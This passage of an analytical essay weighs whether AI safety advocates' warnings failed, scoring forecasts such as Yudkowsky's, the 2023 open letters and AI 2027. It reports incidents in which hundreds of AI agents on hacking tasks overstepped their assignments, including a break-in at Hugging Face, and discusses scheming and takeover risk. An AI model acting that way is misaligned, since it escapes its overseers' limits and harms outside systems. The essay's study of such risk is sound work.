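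Advocates had warned for years that an AI system might pursue a goal by means its developers had not authorised. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that as AI systems gained autonomy, people might face "increasing challenges in controlling them", though he listed this as a long-term risk and gave no date. The incidents partly fulfil these warnings. They involved real organisations, whereas most earlier evidence came from artificial experiments.

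These incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The developers had set the agents hacking tasks, and faults in the tests let them reach outside systems. A sceptic who expected careless testing to cause accidents would not be very surprised. The incidents are stronger evidence against the view that a model would stay within the limits of its assignment, because hundreds of agents went beyond them.

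### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

The clearest failed forecasts by an AI safety advocate are more than twenty years old. They came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to spread the idea that AI could kill everyone. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects forecasts from earlier in Yudkowsky's career to argue that readers should not give his estimates of the danger special weight.

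In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010", and he wrote of the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse". No such technology had appeared by 2010, so this forecast failed. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". That failed too, but it was an ambition rather than a warning, and in the original passage it was only a guess that depended on funding.

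Garfinkel also criticises Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement having a new insight and writing an AI that could improve itself. He thought economic output might then grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week. He set no date, so the forecast has not strictly failed. But progress since 2008 has depended on enormous amounts of data and computing power, as Hanson's side would suggest.

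Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that he had used the ones that came to mind. The examples therefore can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, for the same reason *Wrong Again* can't show how often environmentalists are. They are better evidence of overconfidence, because the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view that AI is almost certain to kill everyone.

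One critic replied that breaking new ground leads to a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. This is a good reason to take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously. Garfinkel answered that readers also need to know whether the chance of extinction is nearer 5% or 99%, and that an original thinker may be bad at estimating it.

Yudkowsky has disavowed his early work and now declines to say when AI will become dangerous. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Nobody has built such a system, so the warning has not yet fallen due, and because it has no date, it may never do so.

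### The open letters of 2023

Two open letters from 2023 made no predictions, although critics also treat them as failed ones. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called on AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Neither text gave a date or a probability. Amodei told the Senate that he and the heads of other major AI companies had signed the second, so its supporters were not only advocates.

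The laboratories did not pause, and they have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. This counts against anyone who thought the next model would probably end the world, but very little against someone who wanted six months of caution because of a small chance of disaster. If the delay would have cost a thousandth of the loss it might prevent, the cost-loss rule would justify it at any probability above 0.1%. The signatories didn't state how large they thought the danger was, so the letter is too vague to score.

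In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, predicted that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043.

### AI 2027

Among advocates' warnings, *AI 2027* is the easiest to check before its deadline. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming at an American company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far beyond human ability, by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, the AI later kills almost everyone.

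*AI 2027* did not claim that events would probably follow its scenario. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but gives people something definite to examine. He said the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began. That forecast had moved later by publication, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

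In early 2026 the authors compared 2025 with their scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and found most of the qualitative predictions on track. The results varied widely:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
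| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, because the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would become about 51. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They later revised the pace to "more like 75%". By the same simple arithmetic, the rise would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

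The forecasters chose the less flattering summary of their results, despite the temptation to grade their own work generously. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power; averaging all 15 equally would have given 75% from the start. The result still depends on debatable choices. Progress on METR's measure of programming ability was 1.04 times the pace predicted by one version of their forecast and 0.66 times the pace predicted by another, which they had published with an error in the graph.

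In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten judged largely correct. One exception was its prediction of a rise in AI-generated propaganda. One *AI 2027* author has since conceded that such propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared", according to Second Thoughts, a blog about AI. OpenAI had made much the same mistake in 2019. Both forecasters seem to have assumed that a shortage of convincing text was holding propagandists back, when finding an audience was harder.

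### Whether the advocates cried wolf

The main warnings compare as follows, as of October 2026:

| Warning | Made in | Probability given | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: planet-destroying nanotechnology | 1999 | None | 2010 | Failed |
| OpenAI: abuse of models like GPT-2 | 2019 | None | None | Partly fulfilled |
| Pause letter and extinction statement | 2023 | None | None | Too vague to score |
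| Yudkowsky: superhuman AI kills everyone | 2023 | "Most likely result" | None | Not due |
| Hinton: AI smarter than people | 2023 | None | 2028 to 2043 | Not due |
| Amodei: AI supplies the missing knowledge for biological attacks | 2023 | "Substantial risk" | July 2025 to July 2026 | Failed for novices in 2025, otherwise unresolved |
| Amodei: AI becomes harder to control | 2023 | None | None | Partly fulfilled |
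| *AI 2027*: superintelligence | 2025 | None for the whole scenario | End of 2027 | Not due, and behind pace |
| Anthropic: harm from models like Mythos | 2026 | None | None | Too vague to score |

An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2025 reached a similar conclusion about the advocates. It responded to two complaints, one of them from the investor Sarah Guo, who said people had expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. The author found no serious claim that either technology would cause extinction, though Victorian doctors had feared that railway travel would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had feared, with good reason, being electrocuted by overhead wires. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists firmly rejected that idea, whereas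 many AI researchers share the fear of AI.

The other complaint was that advocates had called existing models catastrophic and been proved wrong. The author noticed that these critics cited no such predictions, and asked on Twitter for examples. None of the replies gave a specific prediction that had failed, and several pointed to demands for regulation instead. The Future Society, a policy group, had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 calculations, arguing that they might pose an existential risk. Meta had already released a model above that threshold. The author called the threshold a mistake but said that proposing regulation is different from predicting disaster.

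This distinction is the weakest part of the essay. By the cost-loss rule, a proposal implies a judgement about how likely disaster is, even if it doesn't predict one. Someone who would withdraw every model above 10^23 calculations must think those models fairly dangerous, and years of harmless use are evidence against that belief. The essay doesn't count their belief as a mistake because they never made a forecast, so it leaves out the most common way for a cautious campaigner to be wrong, which is to overestimate the danger.

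The author admits that fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, that many of them were sympathetic to the author's views, and that the search may have missed some failed predictions. The author thinks it will be fair to say that the advocates cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years, or by about 2035.

### Sceptics' failed forecasts

People who expected slower progress have made mistakes at least as large. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which he discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. Deep learning is the method behind nearly all current AI, and systems built on it have improved greatly since then. Marcus can reply that they still make some of the errors he described. His title gave no date or measure, so it is as hard to score as the advocates' vaguer warnings.

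Other sceptical forecasts included probabilities. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, people with excellent records of predicting world events gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The first group should therefore lose credibility by a factor of about 22 relative to someone who had said 50%. If Yudkowsky had been 90% sure of his nanotechnology forecast, he would lose credibility by a factor of 9 relative to a sceptic who had said 10%.

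Forecasts for 2025 were too high on some measures and too low on others. In a survey cited by the AI Futures Project, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark progress than those who expected it later. However, its author did not think that having overshot should make forecasters as a group change their views much.

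Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches leading experts in most fields, will fall due in early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, puts the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6% and says Anthropic did not define it precisely enough to test.

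## The backlash against AI safety advocates

People who otherwise agree on little attack AI safety advocates, including officials in the Trump administration, climate sceptics, researchers who study the harm AI already does, and campaigners against the AI industry. Many of these critics call the advocates "doomers". They make four main charges: the predictions failed, the warnings are marketing or a distraction, the warnings sped up the race to build powerful AI, and the fear of AI repeats earlier scares.

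Critics often cite failed predictions, but there is little evidence that these failures caused their hostility. Several had opposed regulation or distrusted experts for years. In September 2026, after years of similar warnings, a new warning attracted far more attention and political support than the earlier ones.

### The charge that the predictions failed

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post the next day, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it in full. Sacks said the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he said, the leading models performed about equally well, companies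 kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things.

Sacks was right that the race was close, closer than *AI 2027* had predicted. But in that scenario take-off didn't begin until 2027, so a close race in 2025 couldn't refute it. Sacks also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", a qualification that people who repeated his opening line tended to omit.

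Casey Mock, who writes about technology policy, made the charge more broadly in March 2026. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) reprints a passage in which he wrote that the doomers' forecasts had been "nearly without exception, wrong", because the future they imagined "keeps failing to materialize". He doesn't name a failed forecast in the reprinted passages, and the dates for most of the best-known forecasts had not yet passed.

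Some critics also make the forecasts sound more certain than they were. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both assert that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, but *AI 2027* makes no such claim.

Critics have made poor forecasts too. A writer for The Argument, an American magazine, reviewed predictions about AI in 2025 and found that people who had relied on their feelings about the technology had done badly.

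### Lost attention after GPT-5

Sacks posted two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic. GPT-5 set records on standard tests but had technical faults, and many users thought it was a step backwards. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can.

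For an MIT Technology Review article, the journalist Garrison Lovely asked 20 people who study or advocate AI safety whether all this had changed their minds. He republished the opening in Obsolete as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Most of them expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. But they were frustrated that officials were using the disappointment to argue against regulation. Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

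In selling GPT-5, Altman had promised an astonishing product. When it disappointed people, safety advocates lost attention, because their warnings also assume that AI will soon become much more powerful. UnHerd attributes the wider fall in confidence that year to businesses that had tried AI and seen little benefit. Neither cause is a false alarm, since nobody had warned that GPT-5 would be a disaster.

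Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that even if AGI were possible only within the next 30 years, many people should be working on the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that people who expected AGI within three years gave GPT-5 a 30% chance of disappointing its users, those who expected it in 20 years gave 60%, and those who never expected it gave 70%. The disappointment should then halve the odds of the three-year view against the 20-year view, but reduce the odds of the 20-year view against "never" by only 14%. Russell and Toner could therefore keep their position almost unchanged, while advocates who had demanded immediate action because AGI was two years away would have to revise theirs.

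### Marketing and distraction

In the 1950s, cigarette companies responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies use a new method, drawing attention to a much larger future harm. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. In early 2023, he writes, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Elon Musk and other executives then signed the letter calling for a pause, which none of them observed. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised the American companies' voluntary rules.

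The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that journalists assume the people who build AI know best what it will do, so the industry sets the terms of the debate whether its staff are making promises or giving warnings. Ball takes many dangers seriously, including disinformation, lost jobs and the power of AI companies. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that regulations written for "a future fantasy" would leave their power untouched.

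Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull The Plug, adds that exaggerated warnings make real ones harder to believe. He thinks rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure, and that people will dismiss these dangers because they suspect each new alarm is a sales pitch. This would be a cry-wolf effect, but Jones cites no survey or experiment that measures it.

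Kayser-Bril describes a sequence of events without showing that the early ones caused the later ones, and he admits that the executives probably didn't plan it together. Talk of catastrophe also hasn't always spared the companies from regulation. Lovely's interviewees counted SB 53, a California AI safety law, as progress for their side. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign in their experiments that talk of catastrophe distracts readers from present harms.

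Other critics accuse the companies of the opposite plan. Strom (2026) claims in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, published on the conservative website Hot Air, that AI companies warn of disaster because they want regulation, which would turn them into a protected cartel. Kayser-Bril and Strom could both be partly right, since a company could want weak rules of its own design and fear strict ones. But if a warning counts as self-interested whether it leads to more regulation or less, nothing a company says could be evidence against the theory that its warnings are self-interested.

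The theory that warnings about AI are marketing also fits some of the people giving them better than others. Anthropic has an obvious interest in being known for powerful technology. Cal Newport joked that the company should win a Nobel Prize in marketing, according to the West Coast Stat Views blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. If the aim was to make the public like AI, the marketing has failed badly. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the companies are in "full panic" about how much people dislike it. Warnings that frighten the public might still impress investors.

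Critics also make a simpler argument, that the companies are hypocrites. Axios gives the obvious response to a company that warns of catastrophe: "Then why are you racing to build it?" Amodei argues in an essay that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) quotes the essay to ridicule it. Amodei's answer may be sincere, but it also justifies his business, so listeners have good reason to give more weight to tests by outsiders, such as the UK AI Security Institute, than to the companies' own warnings.

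### Whether the warnings sped up the race

In early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, quarrelled with Anthropic. According to Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to let the Pentagon use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human supervision, so Hegseth signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Mock compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who wants a Happy Meal after watching endless McDonald's advertisements. He blamed the advocates because they had spent years telling officials that whoever controlled AI would control the future.

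Marcus agreed and went further. He wrote that the advocates, by insisting that AGI was near, had given the AI companies free publicity, made them rich, and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. Governments had then begun to use unreliable systems in war, which could kill thousands or millions of people. He also feared "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

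Some of these ideas have reached people who think about defence. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes a popular essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicts AGI will bring "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". It also quotes a passage of *AI 2027* in which officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and describes such fears as widely shared among defence thinkers.

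Showing that the warnings caused the race is much harder, because nobody knows what governments and companies would have done without them. ChatGPT attracted a huge audience by being useful, and companies advertise their own products. A defence department doesn't need to believe in superintelligence to want software that analyses intelligence or finds flaws in an enemy's computers. The White House is also an awkward example for Marcus, because two of its AI advisers had publicly rejected the idea that AGI was near seven months before his essay.

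The charge is more convincing when it concerns people and money. Mock calls the AI safety community "the world that produced Anthropic", and Anthropic is now one of the leading developers. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk, has paid for safety research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Advocates can defend joining the race by arguing that careful developers are better than careless ones, but this concedes that they joined it.

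None of this depends on the alarm being false. If AI is as powerful as the advocates fear, a true warning would attract generals and investors to the technology at least as strongly as an exaggerated one.

### AI doom as the latest scare

In September 2026, Strom suggested in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* that someone had planned the "AI panic" in advance and staged the incidents that set it off, though he admitted having "no direct proof". The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* argues that warnings about AI follow a familiar pattern of a prophecy, a demand for government control, and a catastrophe that never arrives on time. It notes that the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who published an early book on climate change in 1989, signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. Briggs, in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, calls the fear of AI one more in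 an "endless line of panics" and advises people to unplug the computers.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* makes the case more carefully. Within living memory, people have expected nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, and global warming to destroy civilisation, and so far none has. The article argues that the number of these predictions, and the similar ways they spread through society, suggest a common cause unrelated to how likely each apocalypse is. It accepts that readers should still judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

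Such a list should reassure us only a little about AI. If each of these four dangers had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.9^4, or 66%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 96%. Our survival therefore lowers the odds that the risk was 10% rather than 1% by only about a third. Surviving 20 such scares would lower those odds by 85%, but only if the dangers were independent and had passed, and nuclear war and global warming are still dangers.

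The calculation also treats AI as an average member of the list. People worried about both a nuclear missile and an old accounting program, but the two have little else in common, so the fact that the program was harmless is little evidence about the missile.

The entries are often doubtful. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so it was hardly a false alarm, whatever one thinks of the measures against it. Palladium traces the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War, when writers warned that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. It credits some of them with foreseeing the bombing of cities. The Second World War then killed tens of millions of people, yet the warning is counted as a failure because civilisation survived.

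A list does support the modest conclusion that, if frightening stories about technology become popular whether or not they are true, the popularity of this one is no reason to believe it. Critics still have to answer the evidence from tests and incidents directly. Strom does so in part. He dismisses machines rising against humanity, but he thinks a hostile country with a good AI model is "reason enough to be very worried". Worrall (2026), in *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, argues that breaking into a weak computer system is a long way from ending the world, which is a fair objection to reading too much into the break-in at Hugging Face.

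The Dossier tests the AI warnings with employment data. It attacks a prediction, from a Senate committee report issued by Bernie Sanders, that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Researchers at Yale found that AI's effect on the labour market "remains largely speculative". But the decade has hardly begun, and a forecast about jobs is poor evidence for or against a forecast about extinction.

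Several of these writers treated climate change or the response to COVID-19 as a panic before they turned to AI. Worrall's article appeared on Watts Up With That?, a website devoted to doubting climate warnings. Such writers' distrust of AI safety advocates probably doesn't come from anything the advocates got wrong.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

If false alarms had worn out the public's patience, people should have been indifferent to another warning. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

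Axios counted 142 million views within about a day and a half. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with the views of two similar resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days.

In response, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican who had strongly supported racing China to build AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the technology needed guardrails. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

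Others attacked Coxon personally. Wonkette, a left-wing American site, called his post "a breakdown" and accused him of believing that computers are sentient. The parts of the post that Ball quotes are about companies racing towards superintelligence and don't mention sentience. Jones complained that Coxon gave no evidence and little detail about how AI would kill everyone, and that journalists repeated round numbers such as Hubinger's 10% without asking where they came from. That complaint is reasonable, since nobody can check a probability without seeing how it was reached.

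Coxon was a junior employee making an old argument, so the difference probably lay in the circumstances. Lichtenberg points to public support from Coxon's colleagues and to growing anger about data centres. Polls showed majority opposition to data centres for the first time in February and March 2026, and local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year. New evidence also meant that someone who had doubted Leike in 2024 could reasonably take Coxon more seriously. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

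Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can start with something as trivial as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

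With only a few resignations to compare, nobody can say how much each of these causes contributed. But the episode counts against a simple cry-wolf effect among the public, because even after years of warnings without a catastrophe, the latest warning drew more than 20 times as many views as Leike's.

### What the polls measure

Several polls soon afterwards found that Americans were worried about AI. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey for Politico on 13 to 15 September in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The figure was 61% on the political right and 72% on the left, a small gap by American standards. Nearly half wanted to pause development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people would rather slow AI down than stop it, partly because they want to stay ahead of China. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing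 too fast, according to Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

It is less clear that Coxon's warning changed many minds. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, and if the August poll was about as large, a three-point rise could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

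The Quinnipiac poll also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This does not measure their trust in AI safety advocates. Someone might distrust Altman because he warns of disaster, because he builds the technology he warns about, or because of his data centres. Some people who distrust the companies will trust an independent critic more as a result.

To find out whether advocates have lost credibility, a pollster would have to ask the same question about them, separately from AI companies, before and after a well-known prediction failed. The pollster would also have to distinguish people who think advocates are wrong from people who have never heard of them. Without such a poll, Jones's claim that the public no longer knows what to believe and Lovely's account of advocates losing ground are observations about the debate and don't show how many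 people changed their minds.

### Opponents with money or policy at stake

Sacks's hostility is easier to explain without false alarms. In August 2025 he argued that the doomers' predictions had failed. Roytburg reports that in November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires who had spent more than $1 billion. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race (Fortune, 2026). By August he was accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Americans associate the DMV, which issues driving licences, with slow bureaucracy. Sacks kept opposing regulation while his reasons changed, which suggests that the failed predictions were more a convenient argument than the source of his view.

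He took the $1 billion figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations. This concentration of funding matters, especially when groups with the same funder appear to confirm one another's warnings. But the total covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research, so it doesn't measure spending on publicity.

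Sacks's other evidence was that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this gap to show what effect the donors had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires emphasise. The Quinnipiac poll gives him some support, since 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

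A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and safety advocates can have financial interests too. Anthropic sells AI, and some campaigners depend on the donors Weiss-Blatt identified. But if opponents would have resisted regulation anyway, more accurate forecasts would take away one of their arguments without winning them over.

Violence could also turn people against AI safety advocates, even if they still believe the danger is real. After an attack like the one on Sam Altman's home in 2026, they might blame people who describe AI executives as a threat to humanity and want them to speak more carefully.

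## Whether success in reducing AI risk would be read as proof there was none

Suppose AI far more capable than people arrives, and twenty years later there has been no catastrophe. Critics would probably say the advocates had been wrong, and advocates would say people had listened to them. It might also be that the danger was real, the precautions were useless, and everyone was lucky. The lack of a catastrophe could not show which explanation was right, so people would need other evidence, and somebody would have to start collecting it before the outcome was known.

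### Three explanations for the same outcome

The danger may never have been real. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that models trained to follow instructions on a narrow range of tasks also follow them on other tasks, so more capable systems might behave well without special effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* points instead to how slowly organisations adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. It cites a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

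If AI causes no catastrophe, the danger may still have been real, and safety work may have removed most of it. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) to 7%. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

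A good outcome could also be luck. *Success without dignity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that danger from AI trained by ordinary methods is "likely by default - but not assured". Much depends on things that are hard to predict, such as how accurately the training rewards good behaviour. If these turned out well by chance, humanity could survive without having solved the problem.

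Suppose a listener begins by thinking the three explanations equally likely. In this table, the 93% follows from Greenblatt's estimate and the other starting figures are invented:

| Explanation | Chance of no catastrophe | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was no real danger | 99% | 33% | 41% |
| Safety work removed most of the danger | 93% | 33% | 38% |
| The danger remained and people were lucky | 50% | 33% | 21% |

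If no AI catastrophe happens, that is evidence against the danger having been real and avoided by luck, but it hardly helps anyone tell whether the danger never existed or safety work removed it. If the catastrophe would have killed the person judging, its absence may not even be evidence against luck, because that person could never have observed anything else.

### What to do with the safeguards

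If there was never any danger, the safeguards are a waste and governments should drop them. If safety work removed the danger, governments could end some of that work but not all of it. A training method that reliably produced honest models might be a lasting fix, but monitoring for misuse would have to continue, just as a levee has to be maintained. If people were lucky, they need stronger safeguards, because each new generation of AI would repeat the gamble. At a 50% risk each time, the chance of surviving three more generations would be one in eight.

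Someone who can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger never existed can still apply the cost-loss rule. Suppose he is 90% sure there was never any danger, but sees a 10% chance that removing the safeguards would create a 50% risk of catastrophe. Removing them would then carry a 5% risk overall, so they are worth keeping if they cost less than 5% of what the catastrophe would destroy.

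This reasoning could justify keeping almost any safeguard forever. *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that AI would turn out to be aligned by default. When he said so, people asked whether he shouldn't keep working because of the remaining 1% chance. The essay accepts that 1% of a huge loss is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps 100 times less important. The cost-loss rule supports this, because the most that people should pay to remove a risk falls fiftyfold when its estimated probability falls from 50% to 1%. They might then keep cheap monitoring but give up a ban on larger models.

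### Why success might discredit the advocates

People who predict a catastrophe seem to need one to prove them right. In 1962, after a conjunction of the planets passed without the doom some people had forecast, the Washington Post remarked that prophecy of disasters "requires some form of spectacular proof", according to Christianity Today's *Layman and His Faith Broken Cisterns*. Advocates who succeed in preventing a catastrophe can't offer such proof. If they fail, they may be blamed anyway, because, as *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals* points out, people can always find someone to accuse of negligence after a calamity.

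AI companies also have commercial reasons to make their models reliable, since customers don't want a program that lies to them or deletes their files. *Success without dignity* suggests that companies might invest heavily in accurate training for reasons unrelated to existential risk. A sceptic could then say that the market would have solved the problem without any warnings, and might be right. Even if the danger had been real, avoiding a catastrophe would not prove that the advocates had prevented it.

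Some advocates would deserve to lose credibility. In his 2023 article, Yudkowsky wrote that everyone's death was "the obvious thing that would happen" if somebody built a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances. Survival in those circumstances would be strong evidence against his view but weak evidence against someone who had put the risk at 7%. Critics of "doomers" would probably not distinguish between the two.

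### Why it might not

People credit the ozone treaty because scientists had measured the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, later measured the layer's recovery, and agreed on the chemistry linking the two. No government had measured how much damage the Year 2000 repairs prevented, so better communication would not have settled the argument over them. *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals* is therefore too hopeful in calling the preparedness paradox "almost always a communication issue".

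Preparing for a risk can produce measurements of that risk. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* describes two imaginary civilisations at risk from asteroids. One detects and deflects them, while the other does nothing. As long as they survive, both consider their strategy a success, and the unprepared one has less reason to think asteroids are dangerous because it never looked for any. The prepared civilisation has a list of the asteroids it deflected, which is much better evidence that asteroids are dangerous than its survival is that its strategy worked.

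Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet here too few people conclude that the danger was imaginary. They know what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and governments and former officers have since revealed several false alerts of missile attacks. There is no comparable demonstration of what a hostile superintelligent AI would do, so advocates have to rely more on tests and near misses.

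They also lack an agreed science. A commenter on *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, a post about how AI should behave, wants a robust solution to scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims, and broad agreement among researchers that the solution works. He wants both before companies deploy AI systems that could cause huge problems by conspiring against people. He doesn't expect this to happen in time, and thinks people might get there only after a period of real risk during which AI systems help with the safety research. If people survived that period, prevention and luck would both be part of the explanation.

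### Evidence that could show the danger was real

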